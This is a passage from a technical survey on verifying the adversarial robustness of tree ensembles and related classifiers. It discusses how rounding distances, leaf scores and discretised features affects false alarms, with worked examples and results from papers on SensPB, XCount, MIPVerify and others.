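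Another of their experiments covers L1 and L2, with boosted ensembles of 101 trees. It includes the web spam budget of 0.0002, for which six decimal digits are too few under L2, but such coarse rounding would hardly show in the results. The large-spread condition is the same for L1, L2 and L-infinity at a given budget, so one ensemble can be used for all three, and its L-infinity robustness is a lower bound for the other two at any precision. On web spam, L-infinity robustness was 96% to 97% and accuracy was 97% to 98%, so even the coarsest unit could have lowered the L1 and L2 figures by only a percentage point or two. The same experiment compared these models with large-spread forests that decide by majority vote. On web spam with a budget of 0.0006, accuracy was 85% for the forests and 97% for the boosted ensembles.

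Some practical security checks need no rounding because they use L0 or a scaled version of L-infinity. For two Twitter spam detectors, Calzavara and colleagues verified properties such as limits on how far a spammer could move the model's score by changing one easily controlled feature. CARVE-GBM checked 63,401 web addresses in at most 12 seconds per property, and every one passed.

### Exact verification times in recent work

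Exact solvers are still slow enough to make approximation attractive. In 2025, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared eight ways of training tree ensembles on six datasets, using a MILP solver on a single processor core and an L-infinity attacker. Verifying a whole test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. On each dataset, the slowest model took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Boosted trees were usually the easiest to verify, and most random forests took about ten times as long. Tuning gave each method its own tree depth and number of trees, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the training method and how much from model size.

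The two most efficient methods for training robust forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. This is a serious delay when developers choose a model by training and verifying many candidates. The paper suggests using approximate verifiers at this stage, although a preliminary trial with one heuristic method gave inconsistent results. The paper does not measure false alarms, because its verifier was exact.

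False alarms are hardest to measure on large models, where people most need an approximation, because the comparison requires an exact answer. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) faces the same difficulty in a related counting problem, and compares its approximate counts with exact ones only where the exact counter finished in time. A rounded verifier that agrees with MILP on every input MILP can solve may still raise more false alarms on the rest. Wang and colleagues' stump experiment avoided this problem by using small models, and it still appears to be the most direct measurement of false alarms from rounded distances in tree models.

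### Comparing two models

Timeouts are at least visible in the results, as undecided inputs. Calzavara and colleagues gave SILVA, an exact L-infinity verifier for tree ensembles, ten seconds per input. With a budget of 0.0008, SILVA left 36% of the inputs undecided for the ordinary web spam model. That model's robustness was therefore between 61%, if an attacker could break all of these inputs, and 97%, if an attacker could break none of them. The large-spread model's robustness was 96%, so we can't tell from this experiment which model is more robust.

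A wide range can still show which of two models is more robust. On MNIST with an L0 budget of 3, the ordinary model's robustness was between 23% and 65%, while the large-spread model reached 96%.

A rounded verifier gives a single figure instead of a range, so false alarms are easier to overlook. They can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose models A and B both classify 100 test inputs correctly, and the attacker has an L1 budget of 0.1.

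- For model A, the attacker can break 10 inputs with a single change of 0.05. Another 30 inputs require six changes of 0.019 each, and the remaining 60 have no attack at all.
- For model B, the attacker can break 20 inputs with a single change of 0.05. The other 80 require one change of 0.092 and another of 0.022.

Six changes of 0.019 add up to 0.114, as do the two changes for model B. Both attacks exceed the budget by the same amount, so model A is robust on 90 inputs and model B on 80.

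| Model | Truly robust | Certified with a unit of 0.01 | Certified with a unit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a unit of 0.01, each of the six changes against model A counts as one step. The attack uses 6 of the 10 steps in the budget, and the verifier raises 30 false alarms. The attack on model B takes 9 + 2 = 11 steps, so the verifier correctly rules it out. A developer who relied on this coarse unit would choose the less robust model.

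The error is systematic, because rounding penalises models that an attacker can break only by making many small changes. Using the same unit for two models therefore makes the comparison fair only if the unit is small enough that reducing it further would not change either result much.

### Conservative bounds in training

Wang and colleagues also use their rounded verifier to train stump ensembles, adding one stump at a time. For each possible feature and threshold, their method chooses the two leaf values that minimise the total loss on the training examples, assuming an attacker has changed each example in the most damaging way.

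The loss on an example is e^(−yF), where F is the ensemble's score and y is +1 or −1 depending on the true class. A large positive yF means a confident correct answer and a small loss. Finding the lowest yF within the budget is the NP-hard verification problem, so the method uses the lower bound from the rounded table instead. A lower yF gives a higher loss, so the total is an upper bound on the true loss under attack.

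The method first fills in a table for all the features except the one that the new stump tests. It then computes the result for an attacker who pushes the example to the left of the new threshold and for one who pushes it to the right, and keeps the worse of the two. The new leaf values enter only at this last step, so the method does not need a new table for every pair of them.

When a verifier checks a finished model, a rounding error in the bound matters only if it changes the verdict, but in training it changes the loss even for examples that are safely robust. If the true worst value of yF is 0.5 and the rounded table gives 0.2, the loss rises by 35%, from 0.61 to 0.82, although the verdict is "robust" both times. The training method then gives this example more weight than it needs, possibly at the expense of others.

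For ensembles of deeper trees, Wang and colleagues use the much cruder bound that gives the attacker the full budget for every tree. The results below compare L1 training with an earlier method that trains against L-infinity attacks.

| Model and dataset | L1 budget | Ordinary error, L-infinity training | Ordinary error, L1 training | Verified L1 error, L-infinity training | Verified L1 error, L1 training |
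|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 stumps, shoes | 0.1 | 7.50% | 7.10% | 10.45% | 10.35% |
| 40 stumps, shoes | 0.5 | 9.25% | 12.40% | 57.05% | 32.20% |
| 40 stumps, 1 or 5 | 1.0 | 1.33% | 4.49% | 17.46% | 16.23% |
| 40 stumps, 2 or 6 | 1.0 | 3.91% | 7.73% | 44.22% | 33.46% |
| 5 trees, shoes | 0.5 | 7.85% | 18.71% | 89.54% | 65.18% |
| 5 trees, 2 or 6 | 0.6 | 1.96% | 7.64% | 52.33% | 39.67% |

L1 training lowered the verified error in every row. For the stump ensembles, Wang and colleagues measured this error with the exact MILP solver, so the improvement is real and not a result of training and testing with the same approximate verifier. Their L2 results are harder to trust because three of the four L2 errors for ordinarily trained stumps match, to two decimal places, L-infinity errors listed elsewhere in the paper for smaller models, which suggests a copying mistake.

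The gains at larger budgets came with a higher ordinary error. On shoes with a budget of 0.5, L1 training raised this error by about 3 percentage points for stumps and 11 for trees. The cruder bound may explain part of the difference, since it makes training defend against attacks that no real attacker could carry out. But the tree ensembles were also trained on a sample of only 5,000 images and could use each feature only once on each path to a leaf. Separating these causes would require training the same model with bounds of different tightness, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

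## Rounding model scores instead of distances

A verifier can also keep the distances exact and round the adversarial gains. Calzavara and colleagues use a knapsack table with one column for each distance, where each entry is the largest gain available at that distance. If the table instead has one column for each total gain, each entry is the smallest distance that achieves that gain. Only the quantity that indexes the columns has to be an integer, so the distances need no rounding.

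### A table indexed by gain

Let R be the gain the attacker needs, which is the gap between the ensemble's current total and its decision threshold. Let g be the score step, v a leaf's gain and c its cost. The verifier rounds each gain up to w = ⌈v/g⌉ steps, and the last column of the table is number ⌈R/g⌉. If N(i, q) is the least cost of gaining at least q steps from the first i trees, then

N(i, q) = the smaller of N(i − 1, q) and the least value of N(i − 1, q − w) + c,

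where the least value is over all useful leaves of tree i, and a negative q − w counts as zero. The verifier certifies the input if the last entry is greater than k^p.

In the earlier three-tree example, the required gain for the input (13, 12, 9, 6) is 1.25. With a step of 0.5, this is 2.5 steps, which rounds up to 3. The gains of leaves B, A, D, E and F round up to 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1 steps, and their L1 distances stay at 3, 7, 2, 4 and 3.

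| Trees considered | q = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | **7** |

The last entry, 7, is the true minimal adversarial distance. In general, the p-th root of the last entry is a lower bound on that distance, so one table can replace a binary search over budgets, up to the budget for which the ensemble is large-spread.

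A step of 1 is too coarse. The attacker then needs 2 steps, and leaves D and F provide one each at a total cost of 5, which is within a budget of 6. Their true gain is only 1.0, so the verifier raises a false alarm.

### Where the false alarms fall

Suppose a real attack pushes the input into leaves of r trees, with gains v1, v2, …, vr that add up to at least R. Then

⌈v1/g⌉ + … + ⌈vr/g⌉ ≥ (v1 + … + vr)/g ≥ R/g.

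The left side is a whole number, so it is at least ⌈R/g⌉, and the attack reaches the last column. The entry there is at most the attack's exact cost, which is at most k^p. The verifier therefore does not certify the input, so it misses no attack.

A false alarm needs a combination of leaves that costs at most k^p and reaches the last column although its true gain is below R. Rounding up adds less than one step to each gain, so

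v1 + … + vr > g × ⌈R/g⌉ − rg ≥ R − rg.

The costs are exact, so this combination is a change the attacker can make. A false alarm is therefore possible only if some change within the budget brings the score to within r·g of the decision threshold.

With m trees and a step of g = hR/m, the table needs about m/h columns, and a false alarm can occur only if the attacker can move the score more than a fraction 1 − h of the way to the threshold. For 100 trees and a tolerance of h = 1%, the table needs about 10,000 columns, as many as when distances are rounded with the same tolerance. The number of columns is the same for L1 and L2 because the squared distances never need rounding.

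### Classical approximation schemes

Rounding values is an old way to approximate the knapsack problem. *Fast approximation algorithms for the knapsack and sum of subset problems* (Ibarra and Kim, 1975) gave a scheme whose running time is polynomial in both the number of items and 1/ε, where ε is the largest acceptable loss as a fraction of the optimal value. In the textbook version, the algorithm rounds each value down to a multiple of a step and finds the least weight needed to reach each total of rounded values. The items it chooses always fit in the bag and are worth at least 1 − ε times the optimal value.

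Rounding down suits someone packing a bag, who wants items that fit and are worth at least what the algorithm reports. It also suits an attacker, since every attack found this way works. But a verifier that rounded gains down could miss attacks. If the attacker needs a gain of 1.0 and can reach three leaves within budget, each with a gain of 0.34, the attack succeeds with a total of 1.02. With a step of 0.1, each gain rounds down to 3 steps, and the total of 9 falls short of the required 10.

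A verifier can still use an unmodified scheme if it divides the result by 1 − ε. If the scheme finds a gain of 0.995 with ε = 1%, the true maximum could be as high as 1.005, so the verifier must not certify an input that needs a gain of 1.0.

The verifier's problem is slightly easier than the classical one because the target, R, is known in advance. A scheme that looks for the largest gain must cover every total from the best single leaf's gain to m times that gain, which takes on the order of m²/ε columns, while the verifier can stop at R.

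Neither rounding distances nor rounding model scores avoids the NP-hardness of exact verification, because the inputs in the hardness proof can be extremely close to both the budget and the decision threshold.

### Comparing the two methods

Suppose four trees each have one useful leaf with a gain of 0.32, and the attacker has an L1 budget of 0.1. For each input below, the fourth leaf is at a distance of 0.08, and the other three leaves are all at the distance given in the table. All three inputs are robust.

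| Input | Distance to each of three leaves | Gain needed | Minimal adversarial distance | Distances rounded down to 0.01 | Gains rounded up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0349 | 0.9 | 0.1047 | false alarm | certified |
| 2 | 0.0312 | 1.0 | 0.1736 | certified | false alarm |
| 3 | 0.0349 | 0.8 | 0.1047 | false alarm | false alarm |

For input 1, an attack that reaches three leaves would change the prediction at a distance of 0.1047, which is close to the budget. This distance rounds down to 9 of the 10 available steps, but the verifier rules the attack out when it uses exact distances.

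Input 2 is close to the decision threshold. Three leaves need a budget of only 0.0936, but their total gain of 0.96 is slightly too small to cross it. Rounding each gain up to 0.4 raises the total to 1.2 and causes a false alarm, even though the nearest real attack is 74% over the budget. Score rounding can also cause a false alarm on an input with no attack at any distance.

Input 3 has both problems. Reaching three leaves would slightly exceed the budget, and two leaves have a true gain of 0.64 but count as 0.8. A step ten times finer in either table would be enough to certify the input.

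Since both methods are sound, a verifier can run both and certify an input if either does. If it can run only one, the choice depends on which false alarms the user minds less. A user whose budget is approximate may not mind an alarm about an attack 1% beyond it, while one who distrusts borderline scores may prefer an alarm when an attacker can almost change the prediction.

To check an alarm, the verifier adds up the exact gains of the chosen leaves instead of their exact distances. As with rounded distances, a failed check does not prove that the input is robust. For example, three leaves with a combined true gain of 0.96 and a combined distance of 0.0936 could displace a single leaf that is a real attack, with a gain of 1.0 and a distance of 0.095.

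### Rounding the model itself

A developer can avoid these false alarms by rounding the leaf values before deployment. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) does this for a smoothed classifier, which returns a stump ensemble's most frequent answer on randomly perturbed copies of the input. The more often the ensemble gives that answer, the larger the distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably cannot change.

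Smoothing methods usually estimate this frequency from about 100,000 random samples per input. Horváth and colleagues instead compute it with a table indexed by total score, whose entries are probabilities rather than costs. To keep the table small, they restrict leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 values, when they build the model. The certificate is therefore exact for the deployed model but does not apply to the same model with unrounded leaves. Processing about 2,000 MNIST images with over 500 stumps took around 1.2 seconds in total.

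The same idea would work for large-spread boosted ensembles. If every leaf value is a multiple of 0.001, so is every gain, and a table with columns 0.001 apart can store the gains without rounding. For an input that needs a gain of 2, the table would need only about 2,000 columns. The developer would have to test the rounded model's accuracy, since rounding each leaf value to the nearest 0.001 can shift the total of 100 trees by up to 0.05. Exact verification of large-spread ensembles is therefore hard only when both the costs and the gains have many digits.

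### Leaf values in pseudo-Boolean solvers

Some general-purpose solvers also require a verifier to round scores. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of yes-or-no variables. They note in their slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, that the solvers require whole-number weights, but leaf values are real numbers.

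Their tool, SensPB, tests sensitivity instead of robustness around one input. A model is sensitive to a chosen set of features if two inputs exist that differ only in those features but get different answers. For example, two loan applicants might differ only in their spending, yet the model approves one and rejects the other. The user can also require a confidence gap p, so that the model gives the first input a probability of at least 0.5 + p of being positive and the second a probability of at most 0.5 − p. In terms of total scores, the first must reach at least δ and the second at most −δ, where

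δ = ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p)).

SensPB multiplies every leaf value by a precision factor α and rounds the result to an integer, so scores change in steps of 1/α. For the input that must have a high score, it rounds leaf values up and the requirement δ down. For the input that must have a low score, it rounds leaf values down and the limit −δ up. With α = 100, a leaf value of 0.137 becomes 13.7, which is rounded to 14 for the first input and 13 for the second.

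The rounding makes the constraints easier to satisfy, so every truly sensitive pair still satisfies them. So if the solver proves that no solution exists, the model is not sensitive at the chosen gap. Ahmad and colleagues prove that if the solver finds a solution, one score is at least δ − (m + 1)/α and the other is at most −δ + (m + 1)/α, where m is the number of trees. They call the first property completeness and the second α-soundness. Their completeness corresponds to soundness in a robustness verifier.

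The slack of m + 1 steps has the same cause as the r·g limit, plus one extra step because SensPB also rounds δ. The rounded leaf values add up to a whole number, so the tool could avoid the extra step by rounding δ up and −δ down. This would reduce the slack to m/α without missing a pair.

By default, α is ten times the number of trees, which keeps the slack near 0.1 for any ensemble size. In the main experiments, p was 0.15, so δ was about 0.62. For a model with 60 trees, a reported pair might have probabilities of 62.7% and 37.3% instead of the required 65% and 35%. The answer still changes, so the pair is a false alarm only because the confidence gap is too small. With p = 0, the slack could produce a pair whose answers are the same.

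Ahmad and colleagues measured the effect of precision on one model with 60 trees, again with p = 0.15:

| α | Slack in each score | Lowest possible probability for the positive input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 50.2% | 16.3 s |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 63.6% | 15.7 s |
| 1,500 | 0.041 | 64.1% | 22.4 s |
| 5,000 | 0.012 | 64.7% | 19.6 s |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 65.0% | 16.6 s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006 | 65.0% | 16.7 s |

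Making the step 10,000 times finer had almost no effect on the running time, whereas a knapsack table would have needed 10,000 times as many columns. The solver searches combinations of tests and leaves instead of storing an entry for every possible score, so larger weights don't necessarily require more work. On this model, the coarsest setting saved no time and made the confidence guarantee almost useless.

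The evidence is limited, however, because the precision runs took about as long as the easiest feature in the main experiment, where times for this model ranged from 16 seconds to more than an hour depending on the feature tested. Harder cases might behave differently. The confidence gap affected the time much more than precision did. The time rose from 16 seconds at p = 0.15 to 1,100 seconds at p = 0.4.

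SensPB was also about ten times faster than an exact encoding with real leaf values on two medium-sized models. It took 5.8 seconds instead of 57.2 on one, and 8.3 seconds instead of 106 on the other. The two methods also encode the trees differently, so rounding alone does not explain the speedup.

### Three decimals in XCount

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* examines how much of the input space is sensitive, and its tool, XCount, estimates the number of sensitive regions. A region is sensitive if changing the chosen features can move the model's score by more than a gap G. The user sets the precision of the leaf values, and all the experiments used three decimal places.

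The paper proves that, at the settings used, the estimate is within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability. The proof covers only the error from random sampling, not changes to the leaf values, so the guarantee applies to the count for the rounded model.

Rounding to three decimals can change the difference between two leaves of the same tree by up to 0.001. If two inputs reach different leaves in r trees, the measured gap can be off by up to 0.001 × r, or 0.1 for 100 trees. That is small compared with the gap of 2 used for most datasets, but twice the gap of 0.05 used for the Higgs and Supersymmetry datasets, whose leaf values are much smaller. In that worst case, XCount could count a region in which the score does not change.

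The actual errors are probably much smaller. In the experiments, the two inputs could differ across only one threshold, so only the trees that test this threshold can contribute an error. In the paper's accuracy check, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of the counts from an exact counter, but this check would not have detected such errors because the exact counter also used three-decimal leaf values.

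In the paper's example, a regulator accepts a credit model only if at most 1% of the input space is sensitive, so an undercount could lead the regulator to approve a model that exceeds this limit. Subtracting the largest possible rounding error from G would make the rounded count an upper bound on the true count, leaving only the sampling error.

### Why a follow-up returned to MILP

In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) returned to MILP to find more realistic inputs, not to avoid rounding. A sensitivity search can return unrealistic inputs. In one of their examples, from a classifier of handwritten digits, both images were meaningless blobs. They wanted the solver to prefer pairs that resemble the training data by maximising a measure of realism, and they found the pseudo-Boolean encoding difficult to extend in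 this way. MILP solvers are designed to maximise such quantities. They also accept real leaf values, so the encoding needs no precision factor.

A basic MILP encoding was slower than SensPB, so Varshney and colleagues added constraints that use the problem's structure. If no test on the path to a leaf involves a sensitive feature, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. These leaves cancel out when the solver compares the two scores, and in practice they make up a large fraction of all leaves.

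The resulting tool, SViM, was about five times faster than SensPB on average. With a limit of one hour per test, SensPB timed out on 205 of 1,103 tests and SViM on none. Rounding the leaf values is therefore not necessary for speed, although a pseudo-Boolean solver requires it.

### From sensitivity to robustness

A sensitivity verifier must search the whole input space for both inputs, since it has no known input to start from, and the chosen features can usually change by any amount. A sensitive model can therefore be robust on every input in a test set if the sensitive pairs are all far from real data. If a model is not sensitive to a set of features at p = 0, no attacker who controls only those features can change any of its answers, but a lack of sensitivity at p = 0.15 rules out only large swings in confidence.

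The same rounding rule would apply to a robustness verifier built on a pseudo-Boolean solver. The verifier would round scores in the attacker's favour, and the possible error would again grow with the number of trees. Under L1 or L2, it would also have to round distances, because the budget constraint needs whole-number weights. It would still catch every attack, but it could then raise a false alarm for a combination of leaves that is slightly over the budget, slightly short of the required gain, or both.

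Rounding scores also has limits similar to those of rounding distances. Varshney and colleagues prove that testing sensitivity is NP-hard even for decision stumps. Their proof takes its leaf values from a subset-sum problem. Features that stay fixed add the same amount to both scores, so a table of their possible totals would solve this problem quickly if the leaf values had few digits. Ahmad and colleagues' hardness proof for trees of depth 3 needs only two leaf values, −1 and 1/n, where n is the number of trees. Multiplying by n turns these into small whole numbers, so coarser leaf values would not make that problem easy.

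The running times transfer less well. Varshney and colleagues point out that knowing one of the two inputs allows simplifications that a sensitivity verifier cannot use, and a distance budget adds a constraint that SensPB never had to handle. SensPB's running time is insensitive to α, which is a good reason to try high precision in a robustness verifier, but it does not show that the extra digits would leave that verifier's running time unchanged.

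## Discretised features: smaller computations and a changed attacker

Verifiers have to round costs because feature values and thresholds can have many digits. If every feature takes evenly spaced values, the costs can be whole numbers without rounding. Calzavara and colleagues suggest discretising the features, a common preprocessing step, to keep the table small without giving up exact results. However, discretisation changes which inputs an attacker can use, and a verifier that models this wrongly can raise false alarms or miss attacks.

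### Costs in whole steps

An 8-bit image stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many classifiers divide these numbers by 255, so pixel values are 1/255 apart. If the thresholds lie on the same grid, every L1 distance is a whole number of steps, and a verifier can use 1/255 as its rounding unit without error. An L1 budget of 0.1 is 25.5 steps, but the attacker can only use whole steps, so the budget is effectively 25 steps.

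Powers of ten cannot represent a step of 1/255 exactly, because its decimal expansion, 0.003921568…, never ends. Suppose an attacker has to flip 13 trees, each 2 steps away. The total is 26 steps, or about 0.102, so the input is robust against a budget of 0.1. With a unit of 0.001, each distance of 0.00784 rounds down to 7 units. The total of 91 units is within the budget of 100, so the verifier raises a false alarm. A unit of 0.0001 would give the right answer but require 1,001 columns, while a unit of 1/255 requires only 26.

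Training programs often put a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training data, such as 100.5 on the original scale. Distances can then include half-steps, so the unit becomes 1/510 and a budget of 0.1 is exactly 51 units. Under L2, the unit is the square of the step. The same budget is then 650 units for whole steps and 2,601 for half-steps, and the results are still exact.

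The step size depends on how the classifier rescales its inputs. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists several conventions for image classifiers. One maps brightness to the range from −1 to 1, which makes a step 2/255, so a budget of 0.1 allows only 12 whole steps. Another subtracts the average brightness without dividing. A step is then 1, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 cannot change the image.

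Features with different steps need a common unit. If one feature moves in steps of 1/255 and another in steps of 1/100, the largest unit that divides both evenly is 1/5,100, and a budget of 0.1 becomes 510 units. If a developer divides each feature by its standard deviation, there may be no practical common unit, and the verifier has to round distances down as before.

### Attackers limited to whole steps

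If an attacker can only submit whole-number pixels, some of the smallest changes that would work with real-valued pixels are impossible. For example, lowering a pixel from 103 past a threshold of 100.5 would take a change of 2.5 with real values, but with whole numbers the attacker has to go down to 100, a change of 3.

The same thing happens when a feature must rise above a threshold that lies on the grid. In one example, Calzavara and colleagues let features change only in steps of 0.1. An attacker who wants to raise a feature from 9.1 to above 10 must then move it to 10.1, a change of 1.0, while an attacker without a grid needs a change of just over 0.9.

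These differences add up over features. Suppose an attack has to cross five thresholds, each on a different pixel and half a step away:

| Norm | Cost with half-steps allowed | Cost with whole steps only |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 5 pixels | 5 pixels |
| L1 | 2.5 steps | 5 steps |
| L2 | 1.12 steps | 2.24 steps |
| L-infinity | 0.5 steps | 1 step |

With an L1 budget of 3 steps, a verifier that allows half-steps reports an attack that is impossible with valid images. A smaller rounding unit would not remove this false alarm, because an attacker who can use any real number needs only 2.5 steps.

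The verifier can remove it by rounding each feature's change up to the next valid value. This does not break the rule that distances should only err downwards, because the attacker has to make exactly the rounded change. The verifier must round each feature separately before it adds up the changes for a leaf. If a leaf requires changes of half a step in two features, its distance is 2 steps, although the half-steps add up to 1. If the table needs a coarser unit, the verifier can then round the leaf's total down.

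Large-spread ensembles are also slightly easier to train when the attacker can only move in whole steps. With a budget of 0.1, thresholds on the same pixel in different trees normally have to be more than 51 steps apart, which means at least 52 if they all lie halfway between levels. An attacker with 25 whole steps can cross either of two such thresholds from the same starting value only if they are at most 49 steps apart. A gap of 50 is therefore enough, so six trees can use each pixel instead of five.

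These savings are safe only if the attacker has to use whole steps. Suppose an application shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of four pixels before classifying it. Changing one original pixel by one level changes the average by a quarter of a level. A verifier that allowed only whole steps in the shrunken image would miss attacks.

### Attacks that rounding destroys

Most attacks on neural networks treat pixels as real numbers, so their results show how much rounding matters in practice. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an attack, now known as the Carlini–Wagner attack, that searches over real numbers and then rounds each pixel to the nearest level. The paper reports that rounding slightly weakens the attack, and that searching nearby images with whole-number pixel values can restore its strength. Rounding rarely weakened an older attack that changed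 pixels by 10% of the brightness range, but it matters more for the new attack because the changes are much smaller.

Bu and colleagues found much larger losses when they ran 20 published programs at default settings. Some were attack searches and others were verifiers that can return an attack. Rounding reduced the success rate of 14 of the 20, and 8 lost more than half of their successful attacks.

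| Program | Type | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | attack search | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | attack search | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | attack search | 100% | 23% |
| Planet | verifier | 100% | 46% |
| MIPVerify | verifier | 42% | 0% |
| DeepPoly | verifier | 45% | 44% |

Bu and colleagues warn that the table is not a ranking, because the programs ran on different models and images. The pattern still makes sense, because FGSM changed pixels by 0.3, or 76.5 steps, and rounding makes little difference to such a large change. Programs that search for the smallest possible change stop just across the boundary between two classes, where rounding can easily move the image back.

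For DeepPoly, the two budgets compared were 0.3 and 76 whole steps, which is 0.298. The small effect suggests that rounding a large budget down to whole steps matters little.

Bu and colleagues conclude that verifiers such as Planet and MIPVerify are complete only for real-valued images. On whole-number images they can raise false alarms, but they remain sound because an attacker who can use any real number can also use every whole number.

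The drop from 42% to 0% means that none of the attacks MIPVerify found survived rounding to the nearest level. Not all of the 42% were necessarily false alarms, because a different whole-number image, perhaps slightly further away, might still have fooled the model within the budget. Bu and colleagues' own attack, which searches only whole-number images, succeeded almost every time on the models they tested. Counting the false alarms would require an exact search over whole-number images within the same budget, which they did not run.

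Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared distances instead of success rates. They used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and nine small networks per dataset. For each image, they ran seven attack methods, kept the closest adversarial example, and compared its L-infinity distance with the exact minimum from MIPVerify. On average, this distance exceeded the minimum by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR10. The excess was smaller than 1/255 for about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR10 images.

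An error below one step can still change the verdict. If the true minimum is 24.7 steps and the search finds an attack at 25.4, the search misses an attack within a budget of 25 steps. Both distances are for real-valued pixels, so neither is necessarily the minimum for whole-number images. Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which MIPVerify had not found the exact minimum, about 12% of those from MNIST and 16% of those from CIFAR10, and the searches may do worse on them.

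### Histogram binning during training

Boosted-tree training often involves another kind of discretisation. Testing every gap between neighbouring feature values as a possible split threshold would be slow, so LightGBM and similar programs first sort each feature's values into bins. They add up the training statistics for each bin and consider only the boundaries between bins as thresholds. With 255 bins, a feature has at most 254 possible thresholds, however many trees the ensemble contains.

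The limit helps verifiers that consider every interval between thresholds, because for an ensemble of stumps they never have to consider more than 255 per feature. But the bin boundaries depend on the training data and may be unevenly spaced, so binning alone does not make the costs whole numbers.

The finished LightGBM model stores the boundaries as ordinary thresholds and compares them with the original feature values, so the attacker does not change either. The verifier should measure distances from those original values, as it would for any other tree.

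### Systems that bin their own inputs

Some systems also bin each input before they pass it to the model. The attacker changes the original value, but the model receives only the bin. If the verifier measures distances between bins, it can greatly overestimate how much the attacker must change the original value.

Suppose a system divides the 256 brightness levels into 16 bins of 16 levels each. A pixel at level 47 is at the top of the bin that runs from 32 to 47. The verifier might count each move to the next bin as 16 levels:

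| Target bin | Nearest level in it | Actual change | Distance between bins | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 79 | 64 | 17 | 32 | 16 |
| 48 to 63 | 48 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 16 to 31 | 31 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 0 to 15 | 15 | 32 | 32 | 16 |

If an attack has to raise five such pixels into the next bin, it changes them by a total of 5 levels, but the verifier counts 80. With an L1 budget of 25 levels, the verifier certifies the input and misses the attack.

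The correction follows from the bins between the two values. If two values are n bins apart, there are n − 1 complete bins between them. With bins of width w, the values must therefore differ by at least

(n − 1) × w.

The smallest change that moves a feature from one bin to another is one bin width less than the distance between the bins. The verifier has to subtract a width for every feature that changes bins, because the attacker may start next to a boundary in each of them. If five features change bins, subtracting only one width from the total would leave it four widths too high. Under L2, the verifier subtracts the width from each feature's distance before squaring it. If the bins have different widths, it adds up the widths of the bins in between.

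The corrected distance never exceeds the true one, so using it cannot make the verifier miss an attack. But it lets the attacker move any number of features to a neighbouring bin without using any of the budget, which can cause many false alarms. If the original values are whole numbers, the verifier can add one level to each corrected distance, since even the shortest move across a boundary takes one level. The distances in the table then become 17, 1, 1 and 17.

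A verifier that has the original value does not need the correction, because it can measure the exact distance from 47 to the edge of each target bin, as in the table's third column. Those distances are still whole numbers of levels, so the knapsack table remains small. The correction is useful when only the bin numbers are available.

### Counting thresholds instead of distance

A tree ensemble's thresholds already divide the input space into a grid of boxes, and the score is constant within each box. XCount, the tool from *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, uses this grid to count sensitive regions. It represents each threshold by a Boolean variable that is true if the feature is below the threshold.

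Not every combination of these variables is possible. A value below 3 is also below 4, so the variable for 3 can be true only if the variable for 4 is true. A feature with m thresholds therefore has m + 1 possible combinations, one for each interval, instead of 2^m. In the paper's example, two features with two thresholds each give 3 × 3 = 9 regions.

This division preserves the model's outputs, since all inputs in a region receive the same score. However, XCount measures the distance between two regions by the number of variables that differ, which is the number of thresholds a change crosses. This number can be very different from the size of the change.

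Suppose one feature has thresholds at 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, and another has one at 0.90. Raising the first feature from 0.295 to 0.325 crosses three thresholds with a change of 0.03. Raising the second from 0.20 to 0.91 crosses one threshold with a change of 0.71. A limit of two thresholds rules out the first change and allows the second, while an L1 budget of 0.05 allows the first and rules out the second.

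A robustness verifier that used the number of crossed thresholds as a distance could therefore both miss attacks and raise false alarms. The positions of the thresholds do give a lower bound on the size of a change, which is the gap between the first and last thresholds it crosses on a feature (0.02 in the example). If the change crosses only one threshold, the lower bound is zero, because the two inputs could be arbitrarily close together on either side of it. When the original input is known, the verifier can calculate the exact distance to each region instead.

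The choice of distance also affects comparisons between models. The ensembles in XCount's experiments had between 18 and 4,597 thresholds, and the allowed change could cross only one of them. That change may be much smaller in a model with closely spaced thresholds than in a model with few. A larger model could therefore look less sensitive simply because the test allows smaller changes.

The number of regions grows quickly. Eight features with 10 thresholds each give 11^8 regions, or about 214 million. XCount avoids listing them all by splitting the problem into cases. Each case fixes the intervals of the sensitive features before and after the change, which lets the tool remove branches that no input in that case can reach. It then estimates the combined count from random samples. With a limit of 30 minutes per test, XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 tests. A simpler exact method that represents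 the whole ensemble in one diagram finished 153.

### Grids and Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

A neural network computes its scores through layers of weighted sums and simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input space usually can't be divided into boxes within which these scores are constant. The scores can change between any two points on a grid, so checking only the grid points is not enough if the attacker can also use the inputs between them.

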